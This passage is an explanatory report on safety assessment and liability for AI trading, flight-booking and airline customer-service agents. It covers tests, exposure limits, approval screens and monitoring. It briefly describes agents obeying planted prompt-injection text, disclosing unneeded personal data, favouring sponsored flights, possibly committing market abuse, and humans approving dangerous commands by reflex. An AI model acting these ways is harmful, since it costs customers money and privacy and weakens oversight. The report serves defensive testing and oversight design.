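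Adding a function to an agent can change its risk category. A voice agent that infers callers' emotions from their voices would generally be high-risk, and so would a broker's agent that evaluates customers' creditworthiness before lending them money.

Knowing that an agent is AI doesn't help a passenger who needs a person and can't reach one. A 2024 US law requires airlines to provide free, 24-hour access to a live customer service agent. Spain passed a law in December 2025 that gives customers of large companies the right to speak to a person and gives companies a year to adapt.

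The EU has no equally broad right, but its rules on financial services sold at a distance now let consumers ask for a person when a firm uses a chatbot or similar tool. EU data protection law can also entitle people to human review of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Whether a refused refund is significant enough would depend on the case. Access to a person is of limited use if that person can't change the agent's decision, so an airline has to give its employees the authority to reverse it.

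### Whether users should bear the risk

Brokers have a good argument for making customers bear their own trading losses. The customer chooses the agent, the amount of money and the instructions, and can require approval for each trade. The broker often can't see why an outside assistant placed an order. If brokers had to refund bad trades, some customers would keep their gains and blame the agent for their losses. Suppose a customer makes 100 fair bets, each of which wins or loses $100. He breaks even on average, but if he can recover 30% of his losses by calling them agent errors, he makes about $1,500 at the broker's expense. Brokers would respond by charging all customers more or by banning agents.

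The counterargument is that customers can't prevent many of the mistakes they pay for. Suppose 1% of Robinhood's 150,000 agent accounts lose $50 a year each to duplicate orders. They lose $75,000 in total, so a check that costs the broker $40,000 a year and prevents all of it is worth having. But the average customer loses only 50 cents and will hardly notice, while a broker that bears none of the loss has little financial reason to fix the problem. The customer's consent also doesn't cover other investors, who may lose money if many agents sell at once.

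These arguments largely concern different losses. An investor should bear the loss if a share he asked for falls in price, but if the agent buys ten times as many shares as he asked for, the company that could have checked the order against his instruction should bear the resulting loss. This rule is easiest to apply to an agent in the broker's own app, because the broker can record both the instruction and the order. According to Boston 25 News, Robinhood's support staff can already compare an instruction with what the agent did. With an outside assistant, the developer may have the instruction while the broker has the order, so a fair decision would require records from both.

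The same division suits flight bookings. A traveller who approves a clearly displayed date should bear more of the loss than one whose agent hid a baggage fee or left the date out of the summary. The case for leaving the risk with the customer is much weaker for customer service agents. The passenger didn't choose the airline's agent, can't change its tools and often can't read the policy it applies. The airline can do all three, and it saves money by using the agent.

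## What a safety assessment of each agent must cover

A safety assessment is a documented argument, backed by tests and controls, that a particular agent is acceptably safe in a particular deployment. For all three agents, an assessor defines the deployment, lists what can go wrong and who would bear the loss, tests each hazard against a threshold, checks the controls, monitors the agent in use, and repeats the work when something important changes. The assessments differ mainly in which hazards matter most and how much a human overseer can do about them.

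### The common steps

In industries such as nuclear power, rail and offshore oil, operators write a safety case. It starts with a claim that the system is safe enough for a stated use and breaks this down into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. For a booking agent, the main claim might be that fewer than one booking in 1,000 leaves a traveller with a ticket she didn't want and can't cancel. To support it, the operator needs to know how often the agent picks the wrong ticket, how often travellers notice before they approve it, and how often those who miss the mistake discover it while they can still cancel.

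The people who write a safety case usually want the system to pass. A British inquiry into the 2006 crash of a Nimrod military aircraft, which killed 14 people, found that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An assessor can reduce this bias by writing down, before any tests, which results would stop the agent's launch.

The description of the deployment should name the model and its version, the instructions, the tools and permissions, whom the agent acts for, the expected users and the number of tasks. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority also asks who provides or runs the agent, because a company may not be able to fully inspect or control an outside supplier's agent. A broker that lets customers connect their own assistants does not know the model or the instructions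 in advance. It can assess only its own accounts, tools and limits, and should assume that a customer connects the worst agent they plausibly could.

IMDA ranks hazards by combining likelihood with severity. Severity depends on factors such as the agent's access to sensitive data and how easily someone can reverse its actions, while likelihood rises with autonomy, complexity and exposure to untrusted material. In one of IMDA's case studies, the software company Dayos scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests alone, needs an engineer's approval for another 30%, and doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. An airline could similarly let one agent track bags alone, require an employee's approval for unusual refunds, and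 bar the agent from changing the name on a ticket.

Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* is much shorter, with seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent keeps a clear record of its actions and whether anyone has tested it with prompt injection. The answers can reveal a missing safeguard, but a "yes" doesn't prove that the safeguard works. Google defines a rogue action as one that doesn't match the user's intent. That definition misses cases like a passenger talking an airline's agent into a refund she isn't owed, because the agent is doing what its user wants. For a customer service agent, the assessor therefore has to check actions against the intent of the company that deploys it, and list harms to the customer separately.

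IMDA recommends testing whether an agent completes its task, follows policy, uses the right tools in the right order and handles errors. Public benchmarks can't replace tests on the operator's own tasks. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks and found none that met all its criteria for government use. Two of the biggest gaps were a lack of tasks relevant to the public sector and a lack of measures such as cost and fairness. An airline also needs those measures, though not the public-sector tasks.

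The threshold for each hazard should be a number. If an agent's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 300 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. With one failure, it could be 1.6%, and with three, 2.6%. These upper limits apply only if the tests resemble real use.

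An assessment must also test the agent's controls. IMDA prefers fixed limits in software to instructions in a prompt, and suggests testing those limits by attempting forbidden actions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar approach in its ten principles for agents' identities and permissions. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try. In trading, for instance, the model would choose an order and the broker's software would accept or reject it. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten principles.

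### Monitoring and reassessment

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, argue that tests before launch cover only some of the situations an agent will meet. They propose, at a conceptual level, software that flags unfamiliar inputs and shows a human operator enough of the system's inner workings to decide whether to intervene. Software that checked only inputs would miss some important changes. If an airline shortens its free cancellation period from 24 hours to 12, for example, passengers will ask the same questions as before, but the old answers will be wrong. The policy change itself should therefore trigger new tests.

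IMDA recommends defining in advance what triggers a new review, including model updates, changes to tools and new legal requirements. It suggests a lighter review for minor changes such as prompt refinements. That seems too lenient for these agents, since a single instruction to act only in the customer's interest made GPT-5.1 recommend sponsored flights more often. An operator with a few hundred automated tests can easily run them after every prompt change.

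Operators should also record failures that a control stopped. In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies published voluntary practices for incidents in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that these practices cover near-misses and give unauthorised financial transactions as an example of an incident. However, the practices treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, so they exclude it. The distinction helps engineers find the cause, but an operator should record both kinds of failure because an investor loses the same money either way.

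A gradual launch limits the damage from anything the tests missed. An airline might offer its agent to 1% of passengers first, then expand to more passengers before letting the agent cancel trips.

### A trading agent

Unless a sentence names a source, the figures in the three worked assessments are illustrations, which an operator would replace with its own.

A broker offers an agent in its app that trades shares without asking the customer to approve each order. The customer is the principal and bears the losses from wrong orders, excessive risk and false news. Other investors can lose money if many agents trade alike. The assessor can start with how much the agent could trade before anyone stopped it:

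exposure = order size × orders per second × seconds to stop.

If a faulty rule places five $10,000 orders a second and a person needs 60 seconds to stop it, the agent will trade $3 million in that time. If the price then moves 2% against the position, the loss would be $60,000. A single language model that takes three seconds over each order would trade only $200,000 in the same minute, but 15 agents with the same fault would reach $3 million. So would a simple program that a model had set up to place five orders a second.

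If the investor wants at most $20,000 at risk, the faulty rule reaches this amount with its second order and exceeds it with the third, in well under a second. No person can react that quickly, so the limit on total exposure must work without human intervention. In an account without borrowing, the balance sets this limit, because the agent can't buy more shares once the money runs out. But if the agent can borrow or trade futures, it can lose more than the balance.

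The limit also has to count orders that are still waiting. If it counts only completed trades, an agent with a $20,000 limit could place ten orders of $10,000 before the first one goes through, and each would pass the check. The tester should try this, and also submit duplicate orders and orders with prices that are wrong by a factor of ten.

Another test is to switch the agent off while orders are waiting and check that this cancels them. The broker must also decide in advance what happens to shares the agent has already bought. Selling them automatically would limit one investor's losses, but could deepen a crash if thousands of accounts did it at once. For shares bought without borrowing, it is usually better to keep them and alert the investor.

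If the broker wants each customer to have a 90% chance of a year without a wrong order, the agent's daily error rate over 250 trading days can be at most 0.042%. To demonstrate that rate, the broker would need about 7,100 test days without an error. A program can score that many tests, but the tests have to vary, because repeating one purchase 7,100 times would only show that the agent can make that purchase.

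A tight limit on order size can partly make up for weaker test evidence. After 1,000 perfect test days, the daily error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 0.75 wrong orders a year. If the broker caps orders at $500 and reversing a wrong order costs 5% of its value, the expected loss is at most about $19 a year. The broker may find that acceptable for small accounts and run more tests before raising the cap.

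Stress tests run the agent in a simulated market where prices might fall 10% in five minutes and recover, the price data might freeze, or the exchange might halt trading. The tester can take realistic price patterns from past crashes, but should disguise them so that the model is less likely to recognise them. The tester should record the worst loss, whether the agent stayed within the customer's chosen level of risk, and whether it asked for a price limit before selling everything.

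The agent could also break market rules while trying to help its customer. Testers can leave a confidential tip about a merger in an e-mail the agent reads, or ask it to make a share look popular before the customer sells. They should check both its orders and its report. One form of abuse is spoofing, or placing orders that the trader intends to cancel so that others misjudge demand. Another is the wash trade, in which someone trades with himself to create the appearance of activity. A customer who runs two agents could accidentally make what looks like a wash trade if one agent sells what the other buys. The broker's software can prevent this by refusing to match orders from the same customer.

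To test whether copies of the agent make the same trades, the broker can give 200 copies different portfolios, similar instructions and the same news. Suppose 70% of them buy the same share. If the same happens across 20,000 customers and each order is worth $500, the orders total $7 million. This could greatly move the price of a share that normally trades $5 million a day, even if every customer stays within their own limit.

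The broker therefore also needs a combined limit, for instance 5% of a share's average daily trading, or $250,000 here. It should calculate the average over the previous month, because a limit based on the last minute's trading would rise with the agents' own orders. The selling algorithm in the Flash Crash sold faster for this reason. A combined limit is easier to justify for purchases than for sales, since a limit on sales could stop an investor who urgently needs cash from selling.

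### A booking agent

A company's booking agent compares flights from many sellers and buys one after the traveller confirms it. It makes 100,000 bookings a year at an average non-refundable fare of $420. The expected loss per booking from wrong tickets is

error rate × fare at risk × share of errors found too late to cancel.

Suppose that without a confirmation step, the agent would get 2% of bookings wrong and travellers would discover 30% of the errors too late. The expected loss is then 0.02 × $420 × 0.3 = $2.52 per booking, or $252,000 a year.

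If the approval screen catches 80% of the errors, the error rate falls to 0.4%. The remaining errors are the ones that travellers find hard to notice, so travellers will probably discover them later too. The expected loss is $0.50 if the share found too late stays at 30%, but $1.01 if it rises to 60%. An assessor who changed only the error rate would therefore overstate the benefit of the approval screen. The expected loss is also an average, and in the 60% case 240 travellers a year would lose $420 each.

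Travellers may lose more from missed cheaper flights than from wrong tickets. If in 10% of bookings the agent misses an equally good flight that costs $80 less, travellers lose an average of $8 per booking, about eight times as much as from wrong tickets.

Tests of dates should include requests that people and software read differently. A British traveller may write 3 April as 03/04, which an American would read as 4 March. Many people would say that a flight leaving at 00:20 on Saturday leaves on "Friday night". Tests of names should include nicknames, double surnames and companions whose passports list names in a different order. For baggage, the tester should state what the traveller is carrying and compare total prices. In each case, a program can compare the ticket with the request.

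To test for prompt injection, the tester plants text in reviews, fare conditions and sellers' pages, and revises it when the attack fails. The tester should report separately how often the attack changes what the agent recommends, what it buys and what data it sends out. An agent can also disclose unnecessary personal data without an attack. IMDA describes a test in which Google and several Singapore government agencies had an agent help with applications for social assistance. In many cases, the agent included personal details that the application didn't need. A tester could put a medical condition in the traveller's profile and check whether the agent types it into a seller's form when the booking doesn't require it.

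To measure the effect of sponsored options, the tester runs the same searches with and without a sponsor and compares the total price of the recommended flights. Some travellers in these searches should seem rich and others poor.

The assessment needs to test the approval screen separately. Software should fill the screen with data from the seller's offer. If the model writes the summary and has misread the date, it may repeat the mistake there, and the traveller will approve a date that isn't on the ticket. The screen should show each name as it will appear on the ticket, the weekday as well as the date, the cities as well as the airport codes, the total price with bags, the cancellation terms and any commission.

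That is a lot to read, and IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and making the risk clear. Planting errors in the requests can help the company balance detail against brevity by showing which details users miss. If 80 out of 100 users notice a wrong date but only 30 notice a missing bag, the company should make the baggage line more prominent, or have software compare the ticket with the user's request and highlight any difference.

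The company can also reduce the share of errors found too late by sending the traveller a summary right after the purchase and a reminder before any free cancellation period ends. If this lowers that share from 60% to 40%, the expected loss falls from $1.01 to $0.67 per booking, even if the agent makes as many errors as before.

### A customer service agent

An airline's agent answers questions, rebooks passengers, cancels trips and pays refunds up to a limit. It handles 100,000 conversations a month. The airline is the principal, but passengers bear many of the losses, so the assessor needs thresholds for losses to both.

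Suppose the agent passes 300 tests without a failure. At 95% confidence, its failure rate could still be close to 1%, which would mean 1,000 bad conversations a month. The uncertainty is even greater for rare requests. If only 15 of the 300 tests concern refunds, the failure rate for refunds could be as high as 18%, which would mean 900 failures in 5,000 refund conversations a month. The airline should therefore run a separate set of tests for each serious hazard, rather than relying only on tests that copy the mix of requests its agent receives.

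Policy tests work best near the limits of a rule. If passengers can cancel for free for 24 hours, the tester should try cancelling after 23 hours and after 25. The tester should count wrongly paid and wrongly refused refunds separately, and also has to compare the agent's reply with the airline's records to catch errors like the one Colleen McCarthy reported.

IMDA describes a useful method for testing access to private data. The consultancy Knovel Engineering used seven accounts to test a property company's internal agent across four business areas. Its testers used restricted accounts to ask increasingly indirect questions about areas those accounts weren't allowed to see, and compared the answers with those an authorised account received. They also supplied partly correct technical details to see whether the agent would complete them.

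An impostor could use the same trick on an airline's agent. If he asked, "Is my wife's flight on the 12th?" and the agent replied, "No, it's on the 14th," the agent would reveal her travel plans by correcting him. The airline should test the agent with such questions from the accounts of strangers, former partners and companions on the same booking. Companions are the hardest case, since they may be entitled to see the flight times but not the payment details.

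The tester should also ask the agent in several ways whether it is a person, including late in a long conversation and in the voice version. The agent passes only if it says every time that it is an AI.

The same mistake can harm some passengers more than others. A wrong answer about wheelchair assistance can leave someone stranded, and a bereaved passenger may not have the energy to challenge a refusal. The tester can compare outcomes when the same case is presented in different ways, such as in fluent English, in broken English and as a distressed person's confused account. Small samples can easily miss a difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 95% success rate with one group and a 90% rate with another, the airline needs about 430 test conversations per group.

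Escalation can fail because the agent keeps a case it should hand over, or because nobody is available to take it. If the agent passes 8% of its 100,000 monthly conversations to employees and each takes 12 minutes, the airline needs 1,600 hours of work a month, or about ten full-time employees. A storm that doubles both the number of conversations and the share that need a person would send employees cases four times as fast. An airline staffed only for the average would then keep passengers waiting when they most need help. The test should follow each case until someone resolves it, and check that the employee can see the conversation and has the authority to reverse the agent's decision.

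### When approval becomes a formality

All three assessments depend on how carefully people check what an agent proposes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that tested this. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code, which asked for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the experiment was studying their approvals.

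Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code's ordinary users approved 97% of permission requests. That figure is weaker evidence of carelessness, because most of those requests are probably harmless.

The 13.6% is a poor estimate for investors or travellers. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. A dangerous command is also probably harder to recognise than a wrong date on a ticket. And Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was replacing most of these requests with an automatic check. The decline over a session is more likely than the 13.6% to apply to an investor who approves dozens of orders a week.

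The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that it is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it still misses 11%. Adding a person would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%, because the testers refused just six of the 116 commands that the check let through. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16. There may be no comparable figures for orders, tickets or refunds, and an operator would have to measure how much a second check adds.

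People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks less often about larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This may be partly because people have preferences about plans, while a single command is either needed or not. Still, the difference supports asking investors to approve a plan instead of every order. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, an article in Japanese, NIST warned in August 2026 that frequent requests can lead people to approve by reflex. As an alternative, it pointed to a "flight plan" that a person approves in advance and that limits the agent's actions.

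The Hong Kong company Terminal 3 already pays its staff this way, according to IMDA. Before each monthly payroll, the human resources director sets a maximum total, and secure hardware blocks any payment outside the approved terms. An investor could similarly approve purchases of up to $2,000 a month in ten named shares, with no order above $500, and the broker's software would reject any other order.

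IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions, and how long they take to respond, to find out whether approval still works. A low rejection rate can mean either that the agent makes few errors or that people miss most of them. For example, people will reject 1% of proposals if the agent is wrong 1% of the time and they catch every error, or if it is wrong 10% of the time and they catch one error in ten. Assessors can tell these cases apart by planting errors and measuring the share that people catch. Airports test baggage screeners this way by adding fake weapons to X-ray images. A broker or booking company could do the same with false proposals, provided its software cancels any that a customer approves.

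### Matching oversight to the agent

A trading agent's main safeguards have to be exposure limits and automatic halts, because approving each order is too slow and repetitive. The investor approves the plan at the start, and the broker can still ask them to approve unusual orders, such as one that would put more than a fifth of the account into a single share. If the investor doesn't answer, the software should reject the order. IMDA recommends denying actions by default when approvers can't be reached.

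Approval suits flight bookings much better, because a traveller usually makes few bookings, knows where she wants to go, and bears most of the loss if she is careless. This advantage disappears when a company's travel manager approves 60 bookings a day for other people. The manager doesn't know whether the employee wanted Tuesday or Wednesday, and will probably soon click through the requests as the programmers did. It would be better for each traveller to confirm her own dates and name, and for the manager to see only bookings that break the company's travel rules.

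Employees can't approve everything an airline's service agent does. Spending two minutes reviewing each of 100,000 conversations a month would take about 3,300 hours, or 21 full-time employees, and would remove much of the reason for having the agent. The passenger can confirm a cancellation, but that protects only her. The airline needs limits built into the agent's tools, employee approval for large or unusual refunds, and regular review of a random sample of conversations.

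Sampling takes time to reveal a problem. Suppose an update causes an error in 2% of conversations and employees review 50 random conversations a day. They have a 64% chance of seeing at least one error on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. By then, the agent has given about 200 passengers a wrong answer. A three-day delay would be disastrous for a trading agent that can trade $3 million in a minute. An airline may be able to tolerate it if the errors are reversible and it then finds all 200 passengers in its records and repairs their bookings. Errors that are too harmful to go undetected for three days, such as revealing a passenger's address, need a control that blocks them.

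The table lists the main hazards from the three assessments. The monitoring signals show where to look but don't prove that something has gone wrong. For example, many cancellations soon after booking could mean that the agent picks wrong dates or that a storm has changed people's plans.

| Agent | Hazard | Test | Control | Monitoring signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Orders too large or too many | Duplicate, oversized and simultaneous orders | Exposure limit that counts waiting orders | Number of blocked orders |
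| Trading | Orders remain after a halt | Switch off the agent while orders are waiting | Halt that cancels all orders | Time from halt to last cancellation |
| Trading | False news | Invented reports that look like ordinary headlines | Second source, smaller limit for trades based on news | Trades soon after a report from one source |
| Trading | Market abuse | Confidential tips, requests to fake demand | Block on trades between a customer's own agents | Unusual cancellations, trades before announcements |
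| Trading | Many agents trade alike | Copies with different portfolios and the same news | Combined limit per share | Share of agents buying or selling the same stock |
| Booking | Wrong date, name or baggage | Ambiguous requests, errors planted on the approval screen | Approval screen with data from the seller's offer | Cancellations within 24 hours |
| Booking | Overpriced or sponsored flight | The same search with and without a sponsor | Comparison table with total prices | Price paid against the best fare at the time |
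| Booking | Planted instructions | Attacks that adapt to the agent's behaviour | Payment tied to the approved flight, limited access to data | Payments that don't match an approval |
| Booking | No ticket despite a confirmation | Payment pages that fail | Check of the ticket number with the airline | Confirmations without a ticket number |
| Service | Refund wrongly paid or refused | Cases just inside and outside each rule | Refund limit, employee approval for exceptions | Errors in each direction in a random sample |
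| Service | Private data reaches the wrong person | Indirect questions from other people's accounts | Login before the agent opens a booking | One account asking about many bookings |
| Service | False statement about a booking | Comparison of replies with the airline's records | Confirmation text from the booking system | Repeat contacts within a week |
| Service | Worse treatment of vulnerable passengers | The same case in different wording and voices | Early transfer to an employee | Outcomes by language and channel |
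| Service | No access to a person | Full cases during a simulated disruption | Enough staff with authority to reverse decisions | Waiting times and abandoned requests |
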